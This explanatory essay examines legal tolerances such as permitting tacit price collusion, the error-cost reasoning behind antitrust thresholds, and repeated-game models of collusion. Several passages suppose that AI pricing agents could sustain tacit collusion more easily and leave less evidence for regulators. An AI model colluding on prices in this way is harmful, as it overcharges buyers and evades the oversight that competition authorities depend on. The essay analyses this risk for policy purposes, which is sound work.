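# When AI agents break the assumptions behind permissive legal thresholds

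## What a legal tolerance is and what it can rest on

Two petrol stations across the road from each other can see each other's prices. If each owner expects the other to match any price cut within the hour, neither gains much by cutting, and both may keep their prices high without ever speaking. That is generally lawful. If the owners agree on the same prices by telephone, drivers pay the same amount, but the owners commit a crime punishable in the United States by up to ten years in prison, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Price fixing*.

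In the silent version, suppose each station sells 1,000 gallons a day at a margin of 40 cents a gallon, and so earns $400. If one owner cuts the price by 10 cents, that station draws extra customers until the owner across the road matches the cut. The two stations then split the customers as before, but each earns about $300 a day. An owner who foresees this leaves the price where it is.

Competition law, or antitrust law in the US, distinguishes explicit from tacit collusion by whether the rivals agreed. Collusion is explicit when rivals communicate and agree to limit competition. In tacit collusion, they keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement, by watching and responding to each other. Courts have long known that tacit collusion happens and can hurt buyers, but they mostly allow it.

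A legal tolerance is a rule, threshold or burden of proof that deliberately leaves some potentially harmful conduct unpunished. A gap that no lawmaker has noticed is not a tolerance. Many tolerances took shape when only people could engage in the conduct. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions without a person approving each one. Such agents may be better than people at some of the conduct that the law leaves alone, or may leave less evidence of it. Whether a tolerance should survive that change depends on what originally justified it.

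The justification usually depends on two kinds of legal mistake. A false positive condemns or deters harmless or useful conduct. A court would make this mistake if it punished two stations for raising their prices on the same morning when they did so only because crude oil had become more expensive. A law would make it if it deterred owners from matching a rival's discount. A false negative permits harmful conduct, such as two stations keeping prices high for years by watching each other. Lawmakers who adopt a tolerance accept some false negatives in order to avoid false positives and the expense of enforcement. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often each mistake happens and how much harm it does.

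### Four supports

Four kinds of reason can support a tolerance. This is a working division, not an established legal doctrine, and many tolerances rest on more than one kind.

- Difficulty: people find the conduct hard to carry out, so permitting it does little harm.
- Ambiguity: courts cannot tell the harmful cases from the innocent ones.
- Lack of a remedy: no court order would cure the harm without doing more harm.
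- Detection: the serious cases leave evidence, and the authorities catch them.

Card counting at blackjack is an example of a legal tolerance that may rest on difficulty. A player who remembers which cards have been dealt can tell when the remaining ones favour the player, and bet more at those moments. This takes practice and concentration, and it is legal in Nevada, although casinos often eject people who do it. Using a computer to do the same thing is a felony there, and a second offence carries one to six years in prison under the Nevada Legislature's *Crimes and Liabilities Concerning Gaming*. According to Schnell-Davis (2012), in *High-Tech Casino Advantage Play*, the Nevada Supreme Court held counting lawful because a counter "merely uses his mental skills" on information available to every player, not because counting is difficult. But a player with a hidden computer may be using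 exactly the same information, so that reasoning cannot explain why only the computer user commits a felony. The difference in ability between the two players can explain it, at least in part. Kolber (2013), in *Blackjack and Cognitive Enhancement*, doubts that this difference morally justifies the ban, and points out that casinos lobbied for it to protect their revenue.

Privacy has a similar history. At a US Supreme Court hearing in 2011, Justice Samuel Alito remarked that before computers, most privacy came from the difficulty of gathering information, not from legal protection (quoted in Blackman 2011, *From United States v. Jones*).

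Petrol retailing provides some evidence of how hard tacit collusion is for people. David Byrne, an economist at the University of Melbourne, studied the major petrol retailers in that city from 2007 to 2013. The retailers raised their margins by about 30% without speaking to each other, as UNSW BusinessThink reported in *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*. Australian petrol cartels of the 1990s had needed 40 to 45 telephone calls to coordinate, and retailers in Quebec made up to 65 in a day. Without calls, the staff who set prices in Melbourne had to guess their rivals' intentions from price movements alone. They took roughly five years to reach a stable arrangement, including 18 months of what Byrne called chaos. At one point the dominant retailer priced below wholesale cost for four weeks, partly to show a smaller rival that it would not accept the rival's terms.

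Unlike two stations on a country road, the Melbourne chains also had a private data service, Informed Sources, that showed them each other's prices at every station in near real time. Australia's competition regulator later took the service to court. The difficulty of tacit collusion is therefore a matter of degree. People can do it, but in this case it took a handful of large firms, unusually good data and about five years.

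Measurement error explains only part of the United Kingdom's tolerance for speeding. An approved speed-measuring device may read up to 2 mph too high at ordinary speeds, so a reading of 31 in a 30 mph zone could come from a driver who obeyed the limit. Hatton's (2025) national police guidance, *Guidance on the Enforcement and Disposal of Speeding Offences*, therefore lists a device tolerance of 32 mph for that zone. But the guidance recommends a course or a fine only from 35 mph, and measurement error cannot account for the extra 3 mph. Hatton describes the thresholds as allowing for some deviation from the posted limit, and concedes that they have created a "pseudo speed limit", because many drivers know they can exceed the real one with little risk.

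Petrol prices pose the same problem without a known margin of error. Stations buy from the same wholesale market, so their costs rise together, and the FTC notes that publicly posted prices push each station to respond quickly. In 1997 an Australian judge, Justice Heerey, struck out a price-fixing claim. Australian Competition Law's *ACCC v Mobil Oil Australia Ltd* quotes his reasoning that when price boards are in plain view, parallel prices may well come from observation and independent decisions.

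Investigators may have little evidence to work with, as in the Australian town of Armidale. Petrol prices there stayed very stable for the first 40 weeks of 2014 and were higher than in nearby towns. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) regarded this as a possible symptom of collusion, investigated, found no evidence of a cartel and closed the case. The prices could have resulted from tacit collusion or from a few owners having no particular reason to compete.

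A tolerance may also survive because enforcement would do more damage than the conduct. Courts in the US state of Delaware, for example, seldom hold company directors liable for decisions that lose shareholders a great deal of money. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted properly unless shareholders show something much worse than a bad outcome, such as gross negligence. In a ruling that the law firm Wilson Sonsini discusses, Delaware's Court of Chancery warned that liability for "wrong" decisions would cripple directors' ability to earn returns for investors. A damages award might compensate one set of shareholders but make directors elsewhere too cautious to take worthwhile risks. The court also thought it almost impossible to judge in hindsight whether directors had weighed a risk properly, so the rule rests on ambiguity as well.

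Petrol retailing illustrates the remedy problem. A station owner cannot set a sensible price while ignoring a nearby competitor's, and an order to do so would be hard to obey or police. Market-wide rules can also backfire. In Perth, the authorities let petrol retailers set prices only once a day, so that drivers could shop around more easily. According to Byrne, Perth's retailers settled into a new pricing pattern far faster than Melbourne's because the rule had removed the chance to haggle over when each would raise its price (UNSW BusinessThink gives both accounts).

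Detection makes a tolerance acceptable by limiting how many serious offences go unpunished. Cameras detect most speeding offences in the United Kingdom, and under Hatton's guidance, drivers caught at 50 mph or more in a 30 mph zone go to court. Police who overlook a driver at 33 mph can still expect to catch many of those driving at 55 mph.

Competition authorities can make a similar argument about prices. If the worst price-fixing requires people to talk, and talk leaves traces, then a law that punishes only agreements will still reach the worst cases. The investigation of petrol retailers in Quebec supports this view. Investigators listened in on thousands of telephone calls, searched 90 sites and seized over 100,000 records, according to CSP Daily News. Prosecutors charged 39 people and 15 companies. By April 2015, 33 of those people and seven companies had pleaded guilty or lost at trial,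 and courts had sent six people to prison for a total of 54 months, Canada's Competition Bureau (2015) reported.

A smaller case in Michigan followed the same course. In 2011 state attorney general Bill Schuette charged the owners of five stations within two miles of each other, after an inside source said they had agreed to keep their prices within a penny of one another. *Gasoline stations accused of price fixing* (Michigan Public, 2011) reports that Schuette distinguished this from merely watching a competitor's prices. All five owners later pleaded guilty or no contest, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG).

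These successes are weaker evidence than they look because they include only the cartels that were detected. When it announced some of the Quebec charges, the Competition Bureau (2012) said that price-fixing conspiracies are difficult to detect and prove, and that high or identical prices are not in themselves evidence of a crime. Investigators needed wiretaps in Quebec and an informant in Michigan. The Melbourne retailers did not call each other about prices, so there were no such conversations for investigators to find.

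### When a support fails

Nevada has already dealt with one failure of this kind. In May 1977, casino staff at Lake Tahoe caught blackjack players with small sealed devices strapped to their thighs. State officials couldn't work out what the devices did, so they sent them to the FBI, which reported months later that they were computers programmed to predict blackjack strategy. Schnell-Davis explains that using them was legal, because they did not interfere with the game and nobody had foreseen them when the laws were written. The prosecution failed, and in 1985 the legislature banned such devices, three weeks after the bill was introduced. Counting cards in one's head remained legal.

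The rule rested on the assumption that players would have only their own memories. When that was no longer true of some players, the legislature changed the rule only for them. A failed assumption removes one support from a tolerance, but it does not by itself show that the rule should change, because the other supports may still be enough and any replacement would lead to its own mistakes.

Riemer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it difficult, unstable and error-prone. AI agents do not share those limits, they argue, so the justification collapses. This is persuasive about difficulty. But they also say that the law tolerates some collusion because it is "unverifiable", which is a matter of ambiguity, and they expect AI agents to make lawful and unlawful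 pricing harder to tell apart. A regulator who judged by prices alone would then risk punishing lawful conduct. AI agents could therefore weaken one reason for the tolerance while strengthening another. Partly because of this ambiguity, Riemer and colleagues want firms to have their agents tested and certified before use.

Similar assumptions are made well beyond the petrol market. In August 2026 the AI developer Anthropic wrote in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* that current institutions rest on "assumptions about the sufficiency of oversight at human speed". This general remark, from an article about experiments with groups of agents, some of them on pricing, does not show that any particular legal rule is out of date, but it suggests where to look for rules that are. Anthropic notes that agents can work for longer than people and take in large bodies of information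 at once. This might shorten the years of trial and error that Melbourne's pricing staff went through. An agent that adjusts prices by watching rivals also does not need to telephone anyone.

Ambiguity and the lack of a remedy depend less on human limits. Higher crude oil prices raise every station's costs whether a person or a machine sets the pump price, and an order to ignore a rival's sign is no more sensible when software reads the sign. Difficulty and detection are the supports that AI agents are most likely to weaken. Which legal tolerances depend on the conduct being hard for people, or on serious cases leaving evidence and getting caught? For those that do, how does the balance between false positives and false negatives change once AI agents make the conduct easier or the evidence scarcer?

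## How error costs set a legal rule

Suppose a competition authority suspects that two firms' pricing is harmful but cannot be sure. It can condemn the conduct or permit it, and either choice may be a mistake. Let p be the probability that the conduct is harmful, H the cost of a false negative and F the cost of a false positive. Permitting the conduct is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of permitting is p × H. Condemning is a mistake only if the conduct is harmless, which has a probability of 1 − p, so the expected cost of condemning is (1 − p) × F. The authority should condemn when permitting would cost more:

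pH > (1 − p)F

Rearranging this gives a threshold, p*, above which the authority should condemn:

p* = F / (F + H)

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two costs. If they are equal, the threshold is 50%. If condemning the innocent is nine times as bad as letting the guilty go, the threshold is 90%, which is closer to how most people think about criminal trials. In most American civil cases, including antitrust cases, plaintiffs need to show only that their claim is more likely true than not. Manne points out in *Error Costs in Digital Markets* that this standard minimises the cost of errors only when both kinds of error cost the same.

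### From evidence to a probability

An estimate of p starts from the prior, the probability that conduct of a given kind is harmful before anyone considers the evidence in the case. The evidence then raises or lowers that probability by an amount that depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the conduct is harmful than if it is innocent. If rivals raise their prices on the same day in 80% of harmful cases and 20% of innocent ones, same-day price rises have a likelihood ratio of 4. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of harm after seeing the evidence are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

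Suppose a false positive costs 3, a false negative costs 1, the prior is 10%, and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4. The prior odds are 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 4 gives odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of 4/13, about 31%. This is below the threshold of 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, so the authority should permit the conduct. Condemning it would have an expected cost of about 2.1, and permitting it about 0.3.

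The evidence has tripled the probability of harm to 31%, which is still far below the threshold. To reach it, the authority would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 27, more like a recorded telephone call than a chart of prices. With the original evidence, it should condemn the conduct only if the prior were above about 43%, or if a false negative cost more than 6.75 instead of 1. Even if the two errors cost the same, the threshold would be 50%, so the low prior is enough to protect the conduct in this example. The high cost of false positives widens the margin.

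### The cost of finding out

Investigations and trials cost money too. In this example, an authority that expects to find no evidence with a likelihood ratio above 4 should not pay for an investigation, because it would permit the conduct whatever it found. Suppose instead that a deeper investigation would uncover a recorded agreement in half of the harmful cases and in none of the innocent ones. With a prior of 10%, it would prevent a false negative in 5% of cases. Since a false negative costs 1, the investigation is worth an average of 0.05 per case, and the authority should skip it if it costs more than that. Error-cost analysis means choosing the legal rule with the lowest expected total cost of false positives, false negatives and administration.

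The costs of error also fall on people who never go to court. Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of “Error Cost” Analysis*, gives the example of parking in front of a fire hydrant. If the penalty were ruinous, nobody would park there, so the courts would hear no cases and make no mistakes. But a doctor on the way to save a life would not park there either. F must therefore include useful conduct that firms give up out of caution, and H must include harmful conduct that other firms take up once they see it go unpunished. Baker adds that more false positives do not always make firms more careful, because a firm that expects to be condemned whatever it does has less reason to obey the law.

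### Easterbrook's case for permitting

Manne traces the method to a 1974 article on legal rulemaking by Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner. They looked for the mix of rules that would minimize the total of the harm the law fails to prevent, the useful activity it deters, and the cost of making and enforcing rules. They were mainly interested in how precise rules should be. Paul Joskow and Alvin Klevorick brought the approach into antitrust in 1979 to deal with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out a rival and then raises its prices. The low prices help buyers at first, and a court can only predict whether high prices will follow. Joskow and Klevorick concluded that no single rule would be best for every market.

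Easterbrook (1984), in *The Limits of Antitrust*, applied the method to all of antitrust and argued that courts should lean towards permitting conduct they do not understand. Priest (2010) places the article in a Chicago tradition, associated with Aaron Director and Ronald Coase, of trusting markets more than governments to correct monopoly and expecting judges to make mistakes.

Easterbrook's argument begins with how little judges and litigants know about business practices. Firms try dozens of practices and keep the ones that work, often without knowing why. Competitors who lose customers to a new practice then sue. The judge sees an injured competitor and an unfamiliar practice that the defendant cannot explain well, and is tempted to ban the practice, believing that a ban can do no harm. Easterbrook doubted that even twelve economists with all the available data and an unlimited computer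 budget would agree on whether a given practice was good for consumers. He gave three reasons why courts should err towards permitting a practice when they are this uncertain about it.

Easterbrook argued that most cooperation between firms is useful, so a court that makes mistakes will mostly condemn useful conduct. His example was tying, in which a seller makes customers who want one product take another as well. If 5% of tying arrangements are harmful and courts are wrong 10% of the time, then out of 1,000 arrangements they would condemn 45 of the 50 harmful ones and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Only 32% of the condemned arrangements would be harmful. The court's verdict has a likelihood ratio of 9, which is too low to make harm more likely than not when the prior is 5%. Easterbrook suspected that the real error rate was higher than 10%, since appeal courts had reversed 17.3% of the civil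 antitrust cases they heard in 1983.

Another reason is that the two errors last for different lengths of time. If a court wrongly permits a monopoly, its high prices attract new sellers and the harm shrinks. But when a court wrongly condemns a useful practice, every other firm has to avoid it too. Firms later accused of using it will usually deny it, because admitting it and arguing that it helps consumers is too risky. Judges therefore seldom hear a reason to change their minds. Easterbrook accepted that markets may take a long time to correct a monopoly, and described the purpose of antitrust as speeding up that correction.

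He also argued that the gain from a useful practice is usually larger than the loss from a harmful one. Suppose the two petrol stations together sell 2,000 gallons a day at a price equal to their costs. A practice that saves 10 cents a gallon is worth $200 a day, all of which would be lost if the practice were banned. Now suppose instead that the stations raise their prices by 10 cents and sales fall to 1,900 gallons. Drivers pay $190 more for the petrol they still buy, but the owners receive that money, so there is no net loss on those gallons if everyone's gains and losses count equally. The only net loss comes from the 100 gallons that drivers no longer buy. If they valued that petrol at between zero and 10 cents a gallon more than it cost to supply, the loss is about $5 a day.

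This comparison makes the false positive 40 times as costly as the false negative because it leaves out the $190 overcharge. If we count everything drivers lose, the false negative costs $195, almost as much as the false positive. Manne describes antitrust courts' task as maximising consumer welfare, and an overcharge is a loss to consumers. Easterbrook also left out the money firms spend to win and keep monopoly profits, though he conceded that it could make the total loss much larger.

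The $5 figure also depends on the starting price being equal to cost. If the stations already charged 40 cents above cost, each lost gallon would waste another 40 cents of value, and the daily loss would be $45. Carlton (2023) examines how existing gaps between price and cost affect the harm done by antitrust errors.

Easterbrook supported the outright ban on "naked" price-fixing, in which rivals agree on prices without combining any operations, because cartels "reduce output and produce nothing in return". If the banned conduct has no benefits, F is close to zero, so under the formula even a modest probability of harm justifies condemning it. He leaned toward permissive rules for conduct that might save money or improve a product, such as mergers, tying and manufacturers' restrictions on their dealers.

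The US Supreme Court soon reasoned similarly. American television makers had accused Japanese manufacturers of selling at a loss for many years to drive them out of business. While the case was under way, Easterbrook argued that the Japanese firms would need a cartel lasting at least thirty years to recover such losses. In 1986 the Court sided with the Japanese firms and warned that mistaken inferences in such cases "chill the very conduct the antitrust laws are designed to protect". In 2004 it cited the cost of false positives as a reason not to expand the law on monopolies. *The Easterbrook Theorem* (Wright and Mungan, 2021) lists both decisions among those that built his assumption into the law.

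The Justice Department went further in 2008, proposing to act against dominant firms only when the harm from their conduct was substantially disproportionate to the benefit. The FTC objected that this favoured dominant firms, and a new administration withdrew the proposal the following year, according to Devlin and Jacobs in *Antitrust Error*.

### Do bad precedents outlast monopolies?

Baker, a law professor at American University, regards error-cost analysis as a neutral tool. He argues that the bias comes from the assumptions conservative lawyers and economists use in it, beginning with the claim that mistaken precedents outlast monopolies. The Supreme Court took ten years to overrule its 1967 decision restricting manufacturers' freedom to assign territories to their dealers, and seven to implicitly abandon a 1933 decision about coal producers. General Motors, IBM, Kodak and Xerox, by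 contrast, kept their dominant positions for decades. Dominant firms can also slow the market's correction by keeping new rivals out, as Microsoft did with the makers of competing internet browsers.

Wright and Mungan have a better example. In 1911 the Supreme Court banned manufacturers from setting minimum retail prices, and did not overrule that decision until 2007. Baker responds that the ban was weaker in practice than those dates suggest. From 1919 manufacturers could announce a price policy and refuse to supply shops that ignored it, and between 1952 and 1975 Congress let states permit minimum prices in some industries. Whether the ban was a mistake is also disputed. The case shows that a precedent can last for most of a century, but it is poor evidence of how much harm a mistaken one does.

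A ban also costs less if firms can get most of the same benefit another way. Devlin and Jacobs (2010) make this point against the idea that a wrongly condemned practice is a total and permanent loss. If a court bans the practice that saved the petrol stations 10 cents a gallon, and they switch to one that saves 8 cents, the ban costs $40 a day instead of the $200 it would cost if they had no substitute.

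Comparing a precedent with a monopoly has a more basic problem, which is that a decision wrongly permitting something can also become a precedent. Baker's example is "pay for delay", in which a brand-name drug maker pays a competitor to delay a cheaper generic. Lower courts largely protected these deals for about a decade, until the Supreme Court opened them to challenge in 2013. The FTC estimated that they cost consumers about $3.5 billion a year. Each drug's monopoly would have ended eventually, but while the lenient precedent stood, other companies could make the same deal for other drugs. The fair comparison is between a mistaken ban and a mistaken permission that many firms can use, and it gives no general reason to expect the ban to last longer.

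Wright and Mungan argue that the prospect of sharing in monopoly profits draws in new competitors, and that this limits the cost of false negatives more effectively than the legal system limits the cost of false positives. This is a weaker claim than that markets correct themselves perfectly. They think theory and the available evidence support it, but acknowledge that it is very difficult to test. In most of the article, they assume it is true and conclude that antitrust plaintiffs should have to meet a higher standard than "more likely than not". The threshold formula gives the same result, since p* is above 50% whenever F is greater than H. But this conclusion depends on the assumption, so it can't be used as evidence for it.

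### How long cartels last and what they cost

Easterbrook wrote that cartels "rarely last five years". He used this to argue that if firms had used a practice for five years without losing much of their market, courts should presume that it was good for consumers and dismiss the case. He meant this rule for practices that might have benefits, not for naked price-fixing, but he reasoned that anything that raised prices would probably have collapsed by then.

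The figures Baker cites are evidence against this. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow studied 81 international cartels convicted in the US or the European Union since 1990. The cartels lasted more than eight years on average, with a median of seven. About 28% lasted at least ten years, and 10% lasted 17 years or more. Antitrust enforcement ended 80% of them, so many would probably have lasted longer if left to the market.

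Convicted cartels may not be typical, however, because a cartel that lasts longer gives the authorities more chances to find it. Suppose that every cartel has a 10% chance of discovery each year and that, if undiscovered, half would collapse after two years and half after ten. The authorities would catch about 19% of the short-lived cartels and 65% of the long-lived ones, so the convicted cartels would include more than three long-lived ones for every short-lived one. A study of convictions would then make cartels look more durable than they are.

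The bias could also run in the opposite direction, because the most careful conspirators may keep a cartel going for decades without appearing in the data, and enforcement cuts short many of the cartels that do appear. Baker cites a 2014 working paper by Joseph Harrington and Yanhao Wei that generally supports drawing conclusions about all cartels from the discovered ones. The conviction data are strong evidence that durable cartels are a recurring problem, but weaker evidence of how long the average cartel lasts.

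There is less evidence on prices. Easterbrook cited a 1982 report by FTC staff on electrical equipment, which found that enforcing the ban on cartels had reduced prices by 4% to 10%. He also cited a study in which enforcement lowered the price of bread. These studies measured how much enforcement lowered prices, which would understate the cartels' overcharge if the sellers kept colluding to some extent afterwards. The electrical equipment industry may also not resemble others.

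As a rough illustration, a cartel with sales of $100 million a year that raised its revenue by a similar proportion would take roughly $4 million to $10 million a year from its customers. That is $20 million to $50 million over five years, and $28 million to $70 million over the median of seven years. Replacing Easterbrook's five years with seven therefore raises the cost of a false negative by 40%. In the invented example, H would rise from 1 to 1.4 and the threshold would fall from 75% to about 68%. The probability of harm was 31%, so the authority should still permit the conduct. The evidence on duration refutes one of Easterbrook's supporting claims, but correcting that claim would not by itself reverse a decision when the probability of harm is this far below the threshold.

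All these figures come from illegal cartels, and so from firms that had agreed with each other. Tacit collusion is generally lawful, so there is no comparable list of convictions from which to measure its usual duration or cost.

### How common is harm?

The prior also matters. Easterbrook's tying example treats the cases in court as a random sample of all tying arrangements in the economy. Baker objects that people bring cases because something about the conduct looks suspicious. If half of the arrangements that end up in court were harmful, instead of 5%, a court that is wrong 10% of the time would be right in 90% of its condemnations, not 32%. The rate of harm across the economy is the right prior for an inspector who chooses firms at random, but it is too low for a judge whose cases have been selected, unless the selection is very poor.

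Easterbrook wanted courts to treat suits between competitors with "the utmost suspicion", because a firm can sue to burden a more efficient competitor and has most to gain by attacking the practices that benefit consumers. Devlin and Jacobs partly agree. They would keep a high bar for private plaintiffs but lower it for the FTC and the Justice Department, whose expertise makes them less likely to bring a mistaken case. Baker sees no reason to think that unsuccessful competitors have more influence over officials and courts than the large firms they complain about. A reasonable prior therefore depends on who brought the case and why, as well as on the type of conduct.

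A low rate of harm may also be the result of the law itself. If firms seldom use a practice to hurt competition, the practice could be harmless, or the firms could be afraid of being sued. Researchers cannot tell which by studying the practice only while a ban is in force, but they can compare places with different rules. The 2007 decision on minimum retail prices made that possible because some American states kept a strict ban. Alexander MacKay and David Aron Smith compared the 15 states most likely to apply the new, more lenient rule with the nine most likely to keep the ban, using data on more than 1,000 categories of consumer products. In the lenient states, when prices changed they were usually higher, and the quantities sold were usually lower.

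Baker takes this as a sign that the ban had been preventing harm. Higher prices alone would prove little, because a manufacturer might set minimum prices so that shops could afford better service. But better service should attract more customers, and sales fell. As Baker acknowledges, the study has a significant gap because MacKay and Smith did not systematically establish which manufacturers in the lenient states actually set minimum prices. Joshua Wright, then an FTC commissioner, was among those who questioned how much the study could prove. The study does not settle whether minimum prices are almost always harmless, but it justifies some doubt.

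These disputes stem from a disagreement about how well markets usually work. In *Antitrust Error Costs*, Hovenkamp argues that Easterbrook was rationalising a bias against enforcement. He traces Easterbrook's thinking to George Stigler and Milton Friedman, who in the 1940s and 1950s promoted models in which competition nearly always prevails unless a government restrains it. Someone who starts from such a model will choose a low prior and a low H before seeing any evidence. Hovenkamp and Fiona Scott Morton also argue, in a passage that Manne quotes, that newer economics can explain many more ways a few large firms might harm competition.

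Manne describes most of the newer economics as "possibility theorems", which show that a practice could be harmful under certain conditions but not how often those conditions occur. He thinks that giving a judge with no training in economics more theories to choose from may lead to more mistakes. He is right that a model in which harm is possible does not supply a prior probability of harm. But the same is true of a model in which competition nearly always wins, so his argument cannot justify a low prior either.

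Manne also points out that courts dealing with an unfamiliar business practice usually know neither how likely it is to be harmful nor how much harm or good it might do, so they can't assign values to p, F and H. Baker has likewise written that it is hard to be confident that any particular rule will minimise error costs. Much of the argument is therefore about the presumption, meaning whether courts should assume that conduct is lawful or unlawful until they know more. In *Innovation and the Limits of Antitrust*, Manne and Wright (2010) defend a permissive presumption for new practices. They argue that economists have often suspected monopoly when they first met an unfamiliar way of doing business, and found the benefits only later. This is a good reason to be patient with a practice whose benefits may take time to understand, but it has less force where people already understand how the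 practice works and know that it can raise prices.

### How far the permissive lean was justified

The case for leniency is strongest when many firms use a practice, some of them clearly save money by it, and the firms in question have too little market share to raise prices. False positives are then both likely and costly. Even Baker accepts that the stricter rules of the 1960s and 1970s probably discouraged efficient conduct. But this does not show that false positives cost more than false negatives throughout antitrust. Joskow and Klevorick warned in 1979 that no single rule would suit every market, and Devlin and Jacobs similarly call for separate rules for different kinds of conduct.

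This debate was mostly about single dominant firms, mergers and contracts between manufacturers and dealers, and tacit collusion was never central to it. Easterbrook cited research suggesting that collusion becomes impossible or very unstable once an industry has three substantial competitors. Baker answers with studies linking concentrated markets to higher prices, and with the many international cartels that prosecutors have caught. The cartels prove that people can collude for years when they can talk, but they are much weaker evidence that people can collude when they have to guess their rivals' intentions from prices alone, which is harder. It was therefore reasonable to suppose that successful tacit collusion was fairly uncommon among firms run by humans, though nobody had measured how uncommon.

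Leniency towards it could still be right if that judgement were somewhat wrong. If both the prior and the cost of a false negative in the invented example were twice as high, the probability of harm would be 50% and the threshold 60%, so the authority should still permit the conduct, though by a narrow margin.

The same method can also support a stricter law. In a 2013 book on price-fixing that Baker cites, the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow used decision theory to argue that the legal definition of an agreement should cover rivals who keep prices high merely by anticipating each other's responses.

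## Why rivals may match prices without agreeing

Rivals who never speak can keep prices high because they expect to keep competing with each other. The two petrol stations each sell 1,000 gallons a day at a margin of 40 cents, so each earns $400 a day. If they competed for one day only, an owner who undercut the other by a cent might sell all 2,000 gallons at a margin of 39 cents and earn $780. The other owner would have the same incentive, and neither would have a reason to hold back.

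Now suppose that they compete every day. Each owner follows what economists call a grim trigger strategy, keeping the price high until the other cuts it and then selling at cost forever. An owner who cuts the price gains $380 today but loses $400 on every later day, so cutting is worthwhile only for an owner who cares very little about the future. Economists measure how much an owner cares with the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a dollar of profit that arrives one period from now.

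The same reasoning works for any number of identical sellers. Let n sellers share a total profit of M in each period while the price is high. A seller who leaves the price alone earns M/n in every period, which is worth (M/n)/(1 − δ) today. A seller who undercuts slightly takes almost all of M once and nothing afterwards. The high price therefore holds if (M/n)/(1 − δ) is at least M, which simplifies to:

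δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

To keep prices high without an agreement, two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5, and five need at least 0.8. With more sellers, each has a smaller share of the profit to protect but could still take nearly all of it by undercutting the others.

### What faster responses change

A period here is the time that rivals take to notice a price cut and respond. If they take k days, the cheat collects M for k days, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n, where δ is now the daily discount factor. Faster detection makes k smaller and the condition easier to meet. With an interest rate of 10% a year, it allows the following numbers of sellers:

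| Time before rivals respond | Discount factor over that time | Most sellers who can keep the price high |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.909 | 11 |
| One month | 0.992 | 126 |
| One week | 0.998 | 546 |
| One day | 0.9997 | about 3,800 |

No one expects 3,800 sellers to keep prices high by watching each other, but two sellers, on the same assumptions, could take seven years to respond to cheating and still deter it. Impatience therefore seldom stops a few established firms from colluding, and a machine that responds in a second instead of a day helps them little in this respect. Speed matters more when there are many sellers or the market may not last. If there is a 15% chance each month that the market will disappear, the monthly discount factor cannot exceed 0.85, and the largest number of sellers that could keep prices high this way falls to six.

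The condition also assumes that the sellers have already reached the high price. Game theorists had known since the 1950s that patient players could sustain many outcomes in a game with no fixed end, and James Friedman published the first proof in 1971. Any price from the competitive level to the monopoly level can last if everyone expects it to. The competitive price can last, for example, because a seller who expects the others to sell at cost gains nothing by charging more. But sellers cannot sustain a high price if everyone knows which day will be the last. No seller has a reason to keep the price high on that day, so nobody can threaten to punish a cut made the day before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day.

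### Stigler's obstacles

The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that to keep prices high, rivals must settle on a price, notice when someone undercuts it and punish whoever did.

Settling on a price is hard when sellers have different costs or products, because they prefer different prices. The first seller to raise its price also loses customers until the others follow. Melbourne's petrol retailers took about five years to settle on a price, even with near-instant data on each other's prices.

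Stigler was mainly interested in secret discounts. When manufacturers negotiate privately with each customer, they cannot see each other's prices and have to infer them from lost business. Suppose one seller wins 100 customers by secretly undercutting the shared price. If there are two sellers, the other loses all 100 and will probably notice. If there are five, each of the other four loses about 25, which may look like ordinary turnover.

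Mistaken suspicion can also end the arrangement. Suppose that in each period there is a probability q that sellers mistake a fall in demand for cheating and start a permanent price war. The condition becomes δ(1 − q) ≥ 1 − 1/n. With a δ of 0.99, two sellers could tolerate a q of almost one half, but five could not tolerate a q of one fifth. A seller who is better at telling a slump from a secret discount lowers q, and for large groups this may matter more than responding faster.

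Punishing a rival with a price war also hurts the seller who starts it, as when Melbourne's dominant retailer priced below cost. Rivals who can talk may find it easier to clear up a misunderstanding before anyone starts a price war. In 1956 Stigler compared overt collusion to a telephone and tacit collusion to mental telepathy.

Some markets lack most of these obstacles. In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi discusses a lawsuit over petrol prices on Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts. Customers accused four of the island's nine stations of fixing prices that averaged 56 cents a gallon more than on nearby Cape Cod. A federal appeals court found no evidence of an express agreement and thought the market was well suited to tacit collusion. Each station could easily see the others' prices, so one that raised its price first risked little, and one that undercut the rest would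 gain few customers before they matched it.

### How many people can manage it

Laboratory experiments give some idea of how often people overcome these obstacles. Many use a Cournot market, in which sellers choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output and production costs nothing. A monopolist would produce 50 units and sell them at 50. If sellers don't collude and each chooses the most profitable output given what the others produce, they reach the Cournot-Nash equilibrium. The price is then about 33 with two sellers, 25 with three and 20 with four. Collusion in these experiments means producing less than the equilibrium output, so prices can be well above cost without collusion.

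*Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001; journal version 2004) reviews earlier experiments and reports new ones that used the same design for groups of two, three, four and five sellers. Pairs colluded to some extent, and groups of three tended to produce the equilibrium output. Groups of four or five never colluded, and typically produced at least that much.

A 2018 study by Fonseca and colleagues, cited in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, found a similar pattern among participants who could not communicate. They colluded more when the number of sellers fell from six to four, and more again when it fell to two. The difference between two and three sellers is less certain. A 2014 study by Waichman and colleagues found more collusion with two sellers than with three, but the difference was not statistically significant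 among the managers who took part.

People in these experiments may not have had enough time to learn to collude. In an earlier experiment, participants competed hard for the first 25 to 50 rounds but slowly became more collusive over 1,200 rounds. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated it and got the same result with two sellers. With four sellers, none of their markets became permanently collusive, and average output always stayed above the equilibrium level.

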